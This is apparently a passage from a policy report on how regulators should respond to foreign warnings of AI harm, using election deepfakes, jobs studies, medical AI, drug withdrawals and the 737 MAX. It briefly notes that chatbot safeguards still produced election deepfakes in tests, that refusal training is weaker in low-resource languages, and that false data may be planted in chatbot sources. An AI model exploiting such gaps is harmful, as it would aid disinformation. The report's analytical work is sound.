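Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, which soon tested the forecast on a large scale. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, followed many of the campaigns. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected results in 2024. These falsehoods were few compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw them often already agreed with the message. CETaS confirmed only 16 viral cases in the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It found more in the American campaign but described the volume as "still relatively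 moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?*

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case on a list that *WIRED* compiled in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some candidates, for example, had openly used AI to translate a speech. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed AI videos used a hired actor. In the United States, crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI ones.

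Kapoor and Narayanan's cost argument is good evidence that AI was not essential to any single fake. It is weaker evidence about large numbers of them, because a few hundred dollars per fake adds up. They reply that the hard part is getting people to see and believe a fake, and that AI does not make that easier. They also acknowledge that the list may have many gaps.

Forecasters could have known some of this in advance. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. None of the experiments tested a shocking fake released two days before a vote, so they could not rule out a Slovak-style effect, but they were a good reason to doubt that such effects would become common.

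Safeguards may also have prevented some of the harm. In January 2024, a robocall that took 20 minutes and $1 to make used a fake version of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Fear of punishment may have helped, since *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational consequences. But official preparation was uneven. When CNN asked election officials in all 50 states before the vote, 33 replied, and fewer than half of those mentioned any measure aimed specifically at deepfakes.

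None of these studies could have detected a small effect. If a fake persuaded one voter in 500 to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would shift by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide a very close race but far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

### Early or wrong?

By May 2024, CETaS had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections (17%) since January 2023, according to TechInformed. A year later, IPIE (2025), an international panel of scientists, reported AI incidents in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. The figures are compatible because IPIE counted every reported political use of AI, including harmless ones. AI use in campaigns had clearly spread, whether or not it changed any results.

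In October 2025, an AI-generated news bulletin falsely showed Catherine Connolly, a candidate for president of Ireland, withdrawing from the race. It drew almost 30,000 views in nearly 12 hours before Facebook removed it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Connolly won by a landslide, but the OECD's monitor still classed the video as an incident that had caused harm, because many people had watched and shared it (OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025)). By April 2026, the video had become a foreign warning for Scotland, where the Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) cited it ahead of the election.

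Hungary's election that month was a harder test, because the government was making the fakes. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, found that government actors produced more deepfakes there than in any other EU country. The governing party, Fidesz, lost the election. In the United States, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the November 2026 midterms, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the ads, and the Republican Party suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going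 anywhere*, 2026).

The fakes may have had an effect despite these defeats. Fidesz might have lost by a larger or smaller margin without its deepfakes. Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, warn against judging disinformation by who won, whichever side that was.

The later elections are still better evidence than those of 2024, because campaigns used AI much more. The chatbot companies' safeguards are also not a major reason the warnings did not carry over. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, that found significant flaws in those safeguards only weeks before the vote.

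| Forecast after Slovakia | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Campaigns elsewhere will use AI fakes | Correct |
| A fake will appear days before a vote, when it is hard to rebut | Correct at least once, in Ireland |
| A fake will decide a national election | No established case |

The last forecast, the alarming one, was wrong about "soon". It may still prove right, and because it set no deadline, its supporters can always say it was early. IFES's *Brave New Ballot* argues that the mild results of 2024 are no reason to relax, partly because the volume of synthetic content matters. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists newer tactics, such as attempts to lower turnout and to plant false information in the data that chatbots rely on. An agency that stopped monitoring election deepfakes in 2024 would have done so just as their use began to grow rapidly.

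The focus on whether AI would swing elections also drew attention away from harms that did occur. During Britain's 2024 campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which distressed many of them. Another candidate received online abuse after a rumour that he did not exist, which began because his profile picture looked AI-edited. Stockwell attributes such conspiracy theories partly to exaggerated talk about AI and elections, which suggests that the false alarm contributed to the abuse.

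### Young workers in America and Denmark

Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs have reached apparently opposite results in two countries. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, with software development and customer service near the top. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022, even after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

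A few months earlier, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and again in 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had taken up chatbots, or whose employers encouraged them to, with people who had not. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

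The American and Danish studies could both be right, because they measured different things. The American harm may have carried over to Denmark without showing up in the Danish results. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 7% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment fell by 13% while everyone else's stayed the same, total employment would fall by only 0.9%, which an average with a 1% margin could not rule out. The main Danish comparison was also between people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss graduates whom nobody hired.

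Timing may also explain part of the gap, since the American data ran to mid-2025 and the last Danish survey took place in 2024. Labour law is a less convincing explanation, because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards. Collective agreements could have kept Danish pay stable, but the American study found its effect mainly in employment rather than pay.

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the overall mix of occupations in the United States and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. An American study can therefore also find no effect if it looks at the whole workforce. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London used a design closer to the American payroll study, comparing firms by their exposure to AI. Employment fell by about 4.5% at highly exposed firms, and by about 5.8% in junior positions. These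 results make method a more likely explanation than country for the differing findings, although one British study cannot settle it.

The American estimate may also be too high. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back, which would have hurt young programmers with or without AI. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, but it began before most employers had made much use of chatbots.

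A Danish ministry should therefore treat this warning as unresolved. It could learn more by repeating the American comparison with Danish registers, which record age, occupation and employment. It would also need recent data, because both studies cover only the first years of chatbots, and the models have become far more capable since.

### Eye clinics and kidney tests

An older medical case shows how a system can fail in a clinic even when its model is accurate. In 2018 Google began trying out an AI system in Thailand that checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. It had matched specialists in earlier tests. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described its first months in 11 clinics. The system was designed to reject poor photographs, and it rejected 21% of 1,838, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs were rejected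 had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes looked healthy to the nurse. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

A larger study at nine Thai sites, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, found that the model was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, so the model itself was not the problem. Anyone who concluded from the clinics' experience that AI eye screening fails in Thailand would have been wrong about those nine sites. A much more useful warning would have been that the system rejects photographs taken in bright rooms, because that applies to a badly equipped clinic in Texas but not to a well-equipped one in Bangkok.

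Researchers can also vary the country named in a prompt in the laboratory, but this is much weaker evidence. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each of 284 adults in Bangladesh and asked whether the person had chronic kidney disease. They kept the 156 people whom both models classified correctly, 65 with the disease and 91 without. Then they replaced "Bangladesh" in the prompt with each of 25 other countries and changed nothing else.

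Both models gave the same answers as before when the prompt named the United States or Canada. When it named Norway or Iceland, Qwen3 found only 50 of the 65 patients. Mistral missed only two patients, both when the prompt named Iceland. But when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates, Mistral wrongly classed 20 of the 91 healthy people as ill. The results did not follow real differences in how common the disease is, so the models do not seem to have been using medical knowledge about each country.

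The "Norwegian" patients were still Bangladeshis, with the same symptoms and test results, so this is not a forecast that Qwen3 would miss 15 in every 65 kidney patients in Norway. A real Norwegian hospital would have different patients, more laboratory tests, records in another language and doctors who might overrule the model. Its software might not include the country in the model's input.

Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly, so a new country name could produce new errors but could not correct old ones. Only 55% of the original group met this condition. Some of the smaller drops could also be due to chance. Qwen3 missed six patients with Finland in the prompt, which would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 25 countries.

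The experiment does show that an irrelevant word can change a diagnosis. A hospital in any country can check for this fault in an afternoon by running its own records with and without the country name. Such errors might otherwise be hard to spot because, as Li and colleagues point out, an answer that misreads the context can still look reasonable to someone reading the medical record.

### Harms that stay in one language

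Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data, partly because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with English examples, and this training does not fully transfer to other languages. Automatic filters may also detect fewer harmful phrases in those languages, and companies employ fewer people who can review the conversations.

Some harms are therefore local. If officials in a country where hardly anyone uses the affected language fail to reproduce a fault in English, they could easily dismiss the foreign report as exaggerated. They should first repeat the test in the affected language.

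The opposite mistake, assuming that a model that is safe in one language is safe in another, is more dangerous. Suppose testers make 1,000 risky requests in English and the model refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about three in 1,000 such requests. But this figure applies only to English. The model might answer 50 in 1,000 in the home country's language, and more testing in English would not reveal this.

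A clean record in English can also mislead after launch. If most complaints and news stories about a chatbot are in English, the developer may correct the English answers first and declare the problem fixed. A home agency should have native speakers repeat the tests after each major update. They should write the requests themselves, because translations may lack the slang and mixed languages that local people use.

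### Four reasons a harm may not follow

These cases suggest four explanations for a warning that no harm has followed:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence to look for | What could still bring the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure at home, or very little | American campaigns spent under about $62,000 promoting AI-generated ads in 2024 | Figures for use, such as users or spending | Growth in use |
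| A missing supporting condition | Many countries have no silence period like the one that protected Slovakia's fake recording | Local law, and how people and institutions would respond | A change in the law, or a fall in trust |
| Safeguards added in time | Apple corrected its notification summaries before releasing them in the EU | Near misses, or a test that the old version fails and the new one passes | A new version, or a cut in staff who check the output |
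| A wrong or exaggerated report | The claim that a fake recording decided Slovakia's election | A fresh look at the original case | New evidence about the original case |

Only the last explanation justifies withdrawing the warning. In the other three cases the failure is real, so the agency should keep the warning on file and check it again when the relevant condition changes.

More than one explanation can apply to the same case. The Slovak forecasts relied on an exaggerated claim about the result, and many of the countries they covered also lacked Slovakia's silence period and low trust. Other cases, such as the Danish jobs study, don't fit any of the four explanations yet because nobody has established that the harm is absent.

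People also have an interest in which explanation they choose. A regulator may prefer to believe that its safeguards worked, and a vendor that the report was exaggerated. The Munich Security Conference says AI's limited effect on elections was probably due to a combination of policy guardrails, industry norms, sceptical voters and weak technology. That is plausible, but without evidence for each cause, an agency has little idea what to watch next.

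### When silence abroad is mistaken for safety

An agency can make the reverse error by treating a lack of foreign reports as evidence that a system is safe. A year without reports is weak evidence of safety if few harms in the foreign country become public, and weaker still if few people there use the system.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that a system harms 10 users in every million each year, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. It then hears nothing from a source country for a year. If harms occur and become public independently, the agency should revise its estimate as follows:

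| Users in the source country | Share of harms that become public | Public reports expected if the system is harmful | Chance that the system is harmful after a silent year (50% before it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 2% | 2 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.02 | 49.5% |

A year without warnings is strongly reassuring in the first row, but the agency learns almost nothing from it in the last.

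Much of the world may be closer to the last row. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but that the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The absence of reported harms in these places often reflects poor reporting as well as low use.

Harm can also stay hidden in countries with heavy use and a free press. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that political fakes increasingly spread through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where researchers cannot easily count them. This may partly explain the low totals for 2024.

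Before an agency treats a year without reported harm in another country as evidence that a system is safe, it should ask the vendor how many people used the system there and in which languages. It should also ask a local journalist, doctor or legal aid office how they would have heard about a failure. If they cannot say, the agency should not lower its estimate of the risk.

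## Deciding whether to act on a foreign warning

An agency usually has to respond to a foreign warning before anyone knows whether the same harm will occur at home. Waiting until people at home are hurt defeats the purpose of the warning, but acting on every report would delay many harmless systems. Medicines regulators and aviation authorities have faced this choice for decades and have documented it much better than anyone has for AI.

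### How drug regulators respond to the same danger

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that regulators or manufacturers took off the market between 1953 and 2013 because of suspected side effects.

| Extent of the withdrawal | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
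| One country only | 179 | 39% |

The figures record what regulators decided, not where patients came to harm, so they don't show that drugs often harm people in one country and not in the next, or that regulators ignore each other. A country may have kept selling a drug that was injuring people there, or may have withdrawn one because of injuries abroad. The researchers also had no data on where each drug was on sale. Rawson (2016) points out in *Drug safety* that a medicine withdrawn in only one country may have been approved only there.

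Among medicines that at least one country withdrew, 61% were withdrawn in more than one. For the same reasons, this figure measures how often the decision was repeated, not the chance that a harm carries over.

The study is more useful on how much evidence regulators needed. For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence before the first withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients who fell ill after taking the drug. AI incident databases contain roughly this kind of evidence. The share was only 35% for newer drugs, launched between 2000 and 2008, but that group contains just 26 medicines. An agency that waits for a controlled study before acting on a foreign AI harm would be asking for more evidence than drug regulators usually had.

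For drugs that were withdrawn, the median time from the first report of the side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Some of that delay may have been useful, since a regulator can first add a warning to the label and see whether that is enough.

Regulators looking at the same danger have also chosen different remedies. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths and found that at least 16 remained on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them. One of its examples is troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could fatally damage the liver. Britain withdrew it, while the United States at first kept it on sale and changed the label to require closer monitoring of patients' livers, then withdrew it in 2000.

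Such differences can be reasonable. A side effect may be more common in one population, doctors may prescribe the drug for different illnesses, or the alternatives may be too expensive. Commercial interests can also influence decisions. A home agency that copies the first foreign decision adopts another country's judgment on all of these points, so it should find out what the foreign regulator considered as well as what it decided.

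A comparison within the European Union removes some of these complications, because the countries share an approval system. In *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014) looked at 185 new medicines and the safety letters that regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain published about them. They found 95 separate warnings, including five withdrawals. Only 20 of the 95 warnings came from all four regulators, and 16 came from a single regulator. Each pair of regulators agreed on between 33% and 73% of the warnings. A regulator counted as agreeing if the drug was not on sale in its country.

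When at least two regulators warned, the median gap between the first and last warnings was only 13 days, so the larger problem was that some regulators published no warning at all. Those regulators may have sent letters to doctors without putting them online, which the study could not detect. Regulators agreed more often about the most serious dangers. Three of the five drug withdrawals happened in all four countries, and another happened everywhere the drug was on sale.

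### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, 132 days later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The first crash was about as strong as a foreign warning can be, because both aircraft were the same model and the fault was known before the second crash.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, explains the first crash. Software called MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On this aircraft, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training, so the pilots did not know it existed. Some of the nine contributing factors KNKT lists, such as a badly calibrated replacement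 sensor, were particular to this aircraft. But other airlines' MAX aircraft had the same software and the same dependence on one sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had approved the aircraft, understood much of this quickly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the agency's response. In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop the tail from forcing the nose down. It had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS.

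The redesign took too long. In late November a Boeing official told American pilots that it might take about six weeks, which would have meant early January. According to Insurance Journal (2020), which summarises a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's target date was 12 April when the second aircraft crashed. Even if Boeing had met that date, the redesign would have come 33 days after the crash, a usable lead time of −33 days. Only a temporary measure could have protected passengers, and the FAA had chosen to rely on the pilots.

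In December, FAA staff predicted that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet that they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. To decide whether to ground the MAX immediately, the FAA needed to know whether a few hundred aircraft could safely fly until July, when it expected the fix. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 175 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before July would be about 2%. It would be somewhat higher if many of the 4,800 entered service late, but a second crash would still look unlikely.

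The estimate's weakness was its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. KNKT found that two crews had met the fault on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The first landed safely and the second crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of any failure in two attempts would be 2%. Two crews are a tiny sample, and earlier crews might have recovered without anyone noticing, but one failure in two was still a good reason to doubt the assumption. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about 17%.

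Boeing also had evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387 and increasing exposure to the fault by more than half.

After the second crash, authorities in China, Britain, Australia, Singapore and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days, although it had never crashed in any of those countries. In effect, they wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe. The FAA instead wanted evidence that it was dangerous, and on the evening of 12 March it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, when Boeing showed it flight data and a piece of wreckage that linked the two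 crashes. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff.

Investigators still disagree about why the directive to pilots did not prevent the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands based on wrong sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepts that MCAS was a factor but argues that the crew's management of the flight and the airline's insufficient preparation also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. NTSB (2022) says it published its comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left out the latest version. If the NTSB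 is right, the warning reached Ethiopia but did not prepare people there well enough to use it. An agency that responds to a foreign harm by sending operators a notice should check later whether their staff can follow it.

Grounding the aircraft was expensive too. It lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, far longer than the few weeks Boeing had once predicted for the software fix. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that investigators identified seven safety issues and that Boeing changed the software to use two flight control computers at once. Estimates of a suspension's cost should therefore allow for the investigation finding faults beyond the original one.

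### Responses short of a ban

Drug regulators have many options besides withdrawing a medicine. Onakpoya and colleagues' study of deaths lists several, including a new warning on the label, a rule against prescribing the drug to certain patients, and a letter to every doctor. An agency dealing with AI has a similar range:

| Response | When it fits | On the phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Log the warning | Nobody at home uses the system or plans to | Record the failure mode, and reopen the file if a hospital proposes to buy a similar system |
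| Ask the vendor | The same system, or one like it, is in use or on order | Ask for the version abroad, the number of calls and proof of any correction |
| Test locally | Testers can reproduce the failure without endangering anyone | Run recorded calls from women who turned out to have had heart attacks |
| Add conditions | The system is useful and a safeguard could catch the error | Require a nurse to review every low ranking |
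| Delay | The launch is still ahead and better evidence is coming soon | Postpone the opening until the test results arrive |
| Suspend | People are already exposed to serious harm and no condition would contain it quickly | Send every call to a nurse |

An agency can take these steps out of order or together. It can question the vendor and test the system in the same week, and if the possible harm is severe and would happen quickly, it may have to suspend the system before investigating. Most agencies lack some of these powers, but one that cannot order a suspension can still test a system and publish the result, which may persuade public bodies to suspend their use of it.

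The response should fit the cause. If the model ranks heart attacks too low, the obvious remedy is a software correction from the vendor. That correction would do little about a rule that lets callers wait until morning without anyone checking, just as a more accurate income calculation would not by itself have given Michigan's claimants a fair chance to object.

Conditions, delays and suspensions also need an end date or a test for lifting them. Otherwise a temporary measure can outlast the evidence for it. For the phone line, the ministry might say that nurses will review every low ranking until the system has correctly handled 500 recorded heart-attack calls, including 250 from women. The vendor then knows what to fix, and the ministry will find it harder to lift the condition just because nurses are expensive.

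### A worked decision

Suppose the ministry is deciding whether to hire those nurses. It starts with a base rate, the share of comparable foreign harms that later recur at home, which it estimates at 10%. It then adjusts for each known feature of this warning using a likelihood ratio, which is how common the feature is among harms that recur divided by how common it is among harms that do not. The numbers here are invented because nobody has measured them for AI.

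| What the ministry knows | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The home country will use the same system | 3 |
| The cause lies in the model | 2 |
| Local safeguards are stronger | 0.5 |

Likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so:

odds of recurrence = 1/9 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%.

The ministry expects to lose 20 million if the harm recurs, which has a probability of 0.25. Hiring nurses costs 2 million and would halve those losses. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of 0.25 × 20 = 5 million, while hiring nurses has an expected cost of 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5 million. The ministry should hire them, though the expected saving is only 0.5 million.

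The probability at which the two choices cost the same is the decision threshold:

p* = C / (e × L)

Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the harm will recur at home exceeds p* = C / (e × L), where C is the cost of acting, L is the loss if the harm recurs, and e is the share of that loss that acting prevents. Here p* = 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 20%, so the ministry should act only if the probability is above 20%.

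With a base rate of 5%, the same likelihood ratios give odds of 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. Doing nothing would then cost 2.7 million on average and hiring nurses would cost 3.4 million, so the ministry should not hire them. Hiring becomes cheaper than doing nothing when the base rate is above about 7.7%. Two careful officials could agree about everything in the table and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks a tenth of such harms recur and the other thinks a twentieth do.

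Multiplying the ratios also assumes that they are independent, meaning that each feature is equally informative whether or not the ministry already knows the others. That is doubtful here, since sharing a system matters largely because the home copy may contain the same faulty model. The first two ratios may therefore partly count the same evidence twice. If the ratio for finding that the cause lies in the model should be only 1.33 once the ministry knows that the system is shared, the probability falls to 18%, below the threshold.

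The estimate can also be too low. A fault in the model might be weak evidence that a rival product will cause the same harm but strong evidence that an identical one will. In that case the right ratio for a shared system could be 3 instead of 2, and the probability would be 33%. The best solution would be to count how many past harms with both features recurred. Until someone has collected enough cases, the ministry can at least try several plausible ratios and see whether its decision changes.

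It should also check that it has not counted a safeguard twice. Suppose the stronger local safeguard is a rule to call back every low-ranked caller within an hour. The callbacks may catch many of the errors that the nurses would otherwise catch. If the nurses would then prevent only 30% of the remaining loss, the threshold rises to 33%, and a 25% chance no longer justifies hiring them.

### When to stop arguing and run a test

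Testing the system may settle the matter faster than a debate between the two officials over which past harms are comparable, which could take months. Suppose a test on recorded calls costs the ministry 100,000. The test has a 90% chance of finding the fault if the harm would recur, and a 20% chance if it would not, because the fault may be present while something else prevents it from hurting anyone.

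| Base rate | Chance of recurrence before the test | If the test finds the fault | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 14% | 42% | 2% |

Both officials should now hire nurses if the test finds the fault, since 60% and 42% are both well above the 20% threshold, and otherwise save the money. They still disagree about the base rate, but this no longer affects the decision. Including the price of the test, testing first lowers the expected cost from 4.5 million to 3.6 million with the 10% base rate, and from 2.7 million to 2.2 million with the 5% base rate.

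A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. If the recordings were so unrepresentative that the test found only a third of real faults, an official who began at 25% would still put the chance of a fault at 22% after a clean result. That official should hire the nurses whatever the test finds, so the test would waste money. A test in the wrong language could easily be this weak. Recordings also can't show whether a future manager will cut the number of nurses.

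The length of the test also matters if the phone line is already open, because people are exposed while the test runs. Spread over a year, the expected loss of 5 million comes to about 190,000 in two weeks, and nurses would have prevented half of that. Waiting two weeks therefore costs about 100,000, and the test is still worthwhile. If the test took six months, waiting would cost 1.25 million, more than the test saves. In that case, the ministry should hire the nurses at once and let them go if the test finds nothing, provided it can employ them on short contracts.

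The FAA could have tested its assumption about pilots soon after the first crash by putting ordinary airline crews through the same fault in Boeing's engineering simulator, where KNKT's investigators later recreated the Indonesian flight. Twenty crews would have been enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in three, though not from one in 50. The FAA did agree to simulator sessions, but they were meant to evaluate training for the redesigned software and were scheduled for 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

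### What false alarms cost

With a threshold of 20%, the ministry will often act on false alarms. If every warning it acted on had a 25% chance of coming true, about three in four would be false alarms, even if the ministry had estimated every probability perfectly. A low positive predictive value therefore does not prove bad judgment when acting costs much less than the harm would. But the estimated cost of acting has to include all the effects of a false alarm, and budgets usually omit some of them.

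Delaying a launch also delays the good the system would do. Suppose the phone line would get faster help to 12 callers a year whom the old service would have left waiting too long, but would also harm two callers a year if the fault carries over. Postponing the launch by six months prevents one harm if the fault is present, or 0.25 on average if the probability of a fault is 25%. It also deprives six callers of faster help. On these numbers, delay is a poor choice, and opening on time with a nurse's review is much better. But the ministry should be as sceptical of the estimated benefits as of the estimated harms, because the benefit figure will often come from the vendor.

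The same problem arises in medicine, where withdrawing a drug can deprive patients of an effective treatment and reduce public confidence in medicines generally, as Onakpoya and colleagues note in their study of 462 medicines. A less drastic measure may preserve some of the drug's benefit. Rawson reports that when European countries and New Zealand withdrew rosiglitazone, another diabetes drug, Australia, Canada and the United States kept it available under strict restrictions.

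False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. Zeitoun and colleagues suggest that some regulators may have held back safety letters for fear of sending doctors more than they could absorb. The study did not measure whether doctors were in fact paying less attention, so the size of this cost is unknown. It can still be built into the decision. If F is the cost of a false alarm to the agency's credibility, the threshold becomes:

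p* = (C + F) / (e × L + F)

With F at 1 million, the ministry's threshold rises from 20% to 27%, so a 25% chance no longer justifies hiring the nurses. A ministry that worries about its credibility therefore has a reason to demand stronger evidence. But it could use the same argument to excuse almost any failure to act, so it should write down its figure for F before it knows which warning it will be assessing.

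The choice of response affects F too. If nothing turns up, an agency loses a good deal of credibility if it announced a suspension on the evening news, but almost none if it only questioned the vendor or ran a test on recorded calls, because the public never received a warning. This is another reason to use the quieter responses first when there is time. However, an agency that keeps quiet about a serious danger that turns out to be real will lose far more trust than it would have lost through a false alarm.

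When the agency warns the public, it can state the probability. People who hear that a harm has a one in four chance of recurring have less reason to feel misled if it doesn't. If the agency later withdraws the warning, it should announce this, explain why, and be prepared to reinstate it. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974 after reports of deaths, allowed it back in 1995, and withdrew it again in 1999.

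## Setting up a monitoring programme and scoring it

A ministry can handle a single foreign warning with a borrowed statistician and a few meetings, but it needs permanent staff and consistent records to handle dozens a year and find out later how many were right. No country appears to have published results from such a programme for AI, so anyone starting one has to draw on other fields and learn from the mistakes in past cases.

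### Staff, languages and the watch list

A small country could probably start with five people: a head, two analysts who read foreign reports, an engineer who can test software, and a statistician. The engineer is the easiest to leave out because contractors can run tests, but hiring a contractor takes weeks, and until then the team would have to rely on the vendor to say whether a fault is present.

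The team should choose its source countries first and then find people who speak their languages. Machine translation is good enough for a first look at the foreign press, but anything that depends on wording, such as a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis, needs a native speaker. The team could pay a journalist or doctoral student in each source country for a few hours a week, who would also know which hospital or legal aid office to phone.

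Local contacts can find harms that would not appear in companies' data. Gomez and colleagues describe a group of Russian influence campaigns discovered through intelligence work, journalism and media audits. Even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

The watch list starts with AI systems in use or on order at home, which can be hard to find. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, organised a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries. Its summary of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), notes that often only the companies that build and run a system know where it is used. After an incident, investigators frequently cannot tell which system was involved or where else it is running. The team's first job may therefore be to ask every public body for the vendor, version and launch date of each AI system it uses.

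A team of five could perhaps follow 20 systems closely. Each system needs one responsible analyst, one or two source countries, and contacts at the vendor and the foreign regulator. Confidentiality agreements and contract clauses take months to negotiate, so the team should start on them before it has a warning to discuss.

### Who decides, and when

The Future Society warns in its summary that reporting rules without enforcement only document incidents faster. For each system on the list, the programme should name an official who can delay or suspend it, along with a deputy. The official should answer each warning in writing within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, and give a reason if they decide not to act. A copy of each warning should go to someone outside the department that runs the system, in case its managers ignore warnings as Robodebt's did.

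The team can sort new reports weekly and review open warnings monthly. It also needs to reopen a file whenever the vendor changes the version or the operator cuts staff. Once a year it should revise the watch list and score the forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

A rehearsal is an easy way to find weak points. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend walking through real incidents to find rules that people cannot apply under time pressure. A team could replay the Michigan benefits case, revealing each document at the point in the timeline when it first appeared, to see when someone would have phoned the minister.

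### A model record

This is how the team might fill in a record for the invented phone line:

| Field | Entry |
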